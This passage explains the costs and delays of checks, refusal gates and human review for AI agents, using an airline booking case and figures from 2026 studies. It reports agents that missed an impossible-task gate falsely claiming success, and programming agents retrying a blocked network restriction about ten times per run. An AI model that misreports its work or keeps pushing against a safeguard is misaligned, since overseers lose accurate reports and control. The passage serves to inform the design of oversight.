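Cost and delay can also change the choice. The check in the worked case stops 95 actions. If each stop leads to another attempt that takes 20 seconds, customers wait about 32 minutes in total. If staff instead spend two minutes on each stopped action, the airline pays for more than three hours of work, or 3.8 minutes for each wrong action the check caught.

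Agents with nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

An early refusal can save money. *CURA* (2026) tested a gate that looks for impossible tasks before an agent starts work. It refused 20 of 27 such tasks, and the 20 refusals together cost less than one average task. The seven it missed each cost 2.8 times as much as an average task, and every one ended with the agent falsely claiming success.

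A block later in a task can lead to many repeated calls if the agent keeps trying. In *Permission Denied* (2026), programming agents that ran into a restriction on network access were refused an average of 10.5 times per run. The airline should include every repeated call in its costs, and record the longest delays as well as the average. If an employee approves a booking the next morning but the $212 seat has gone, the airline should count the booking as a correct action that was never completed.
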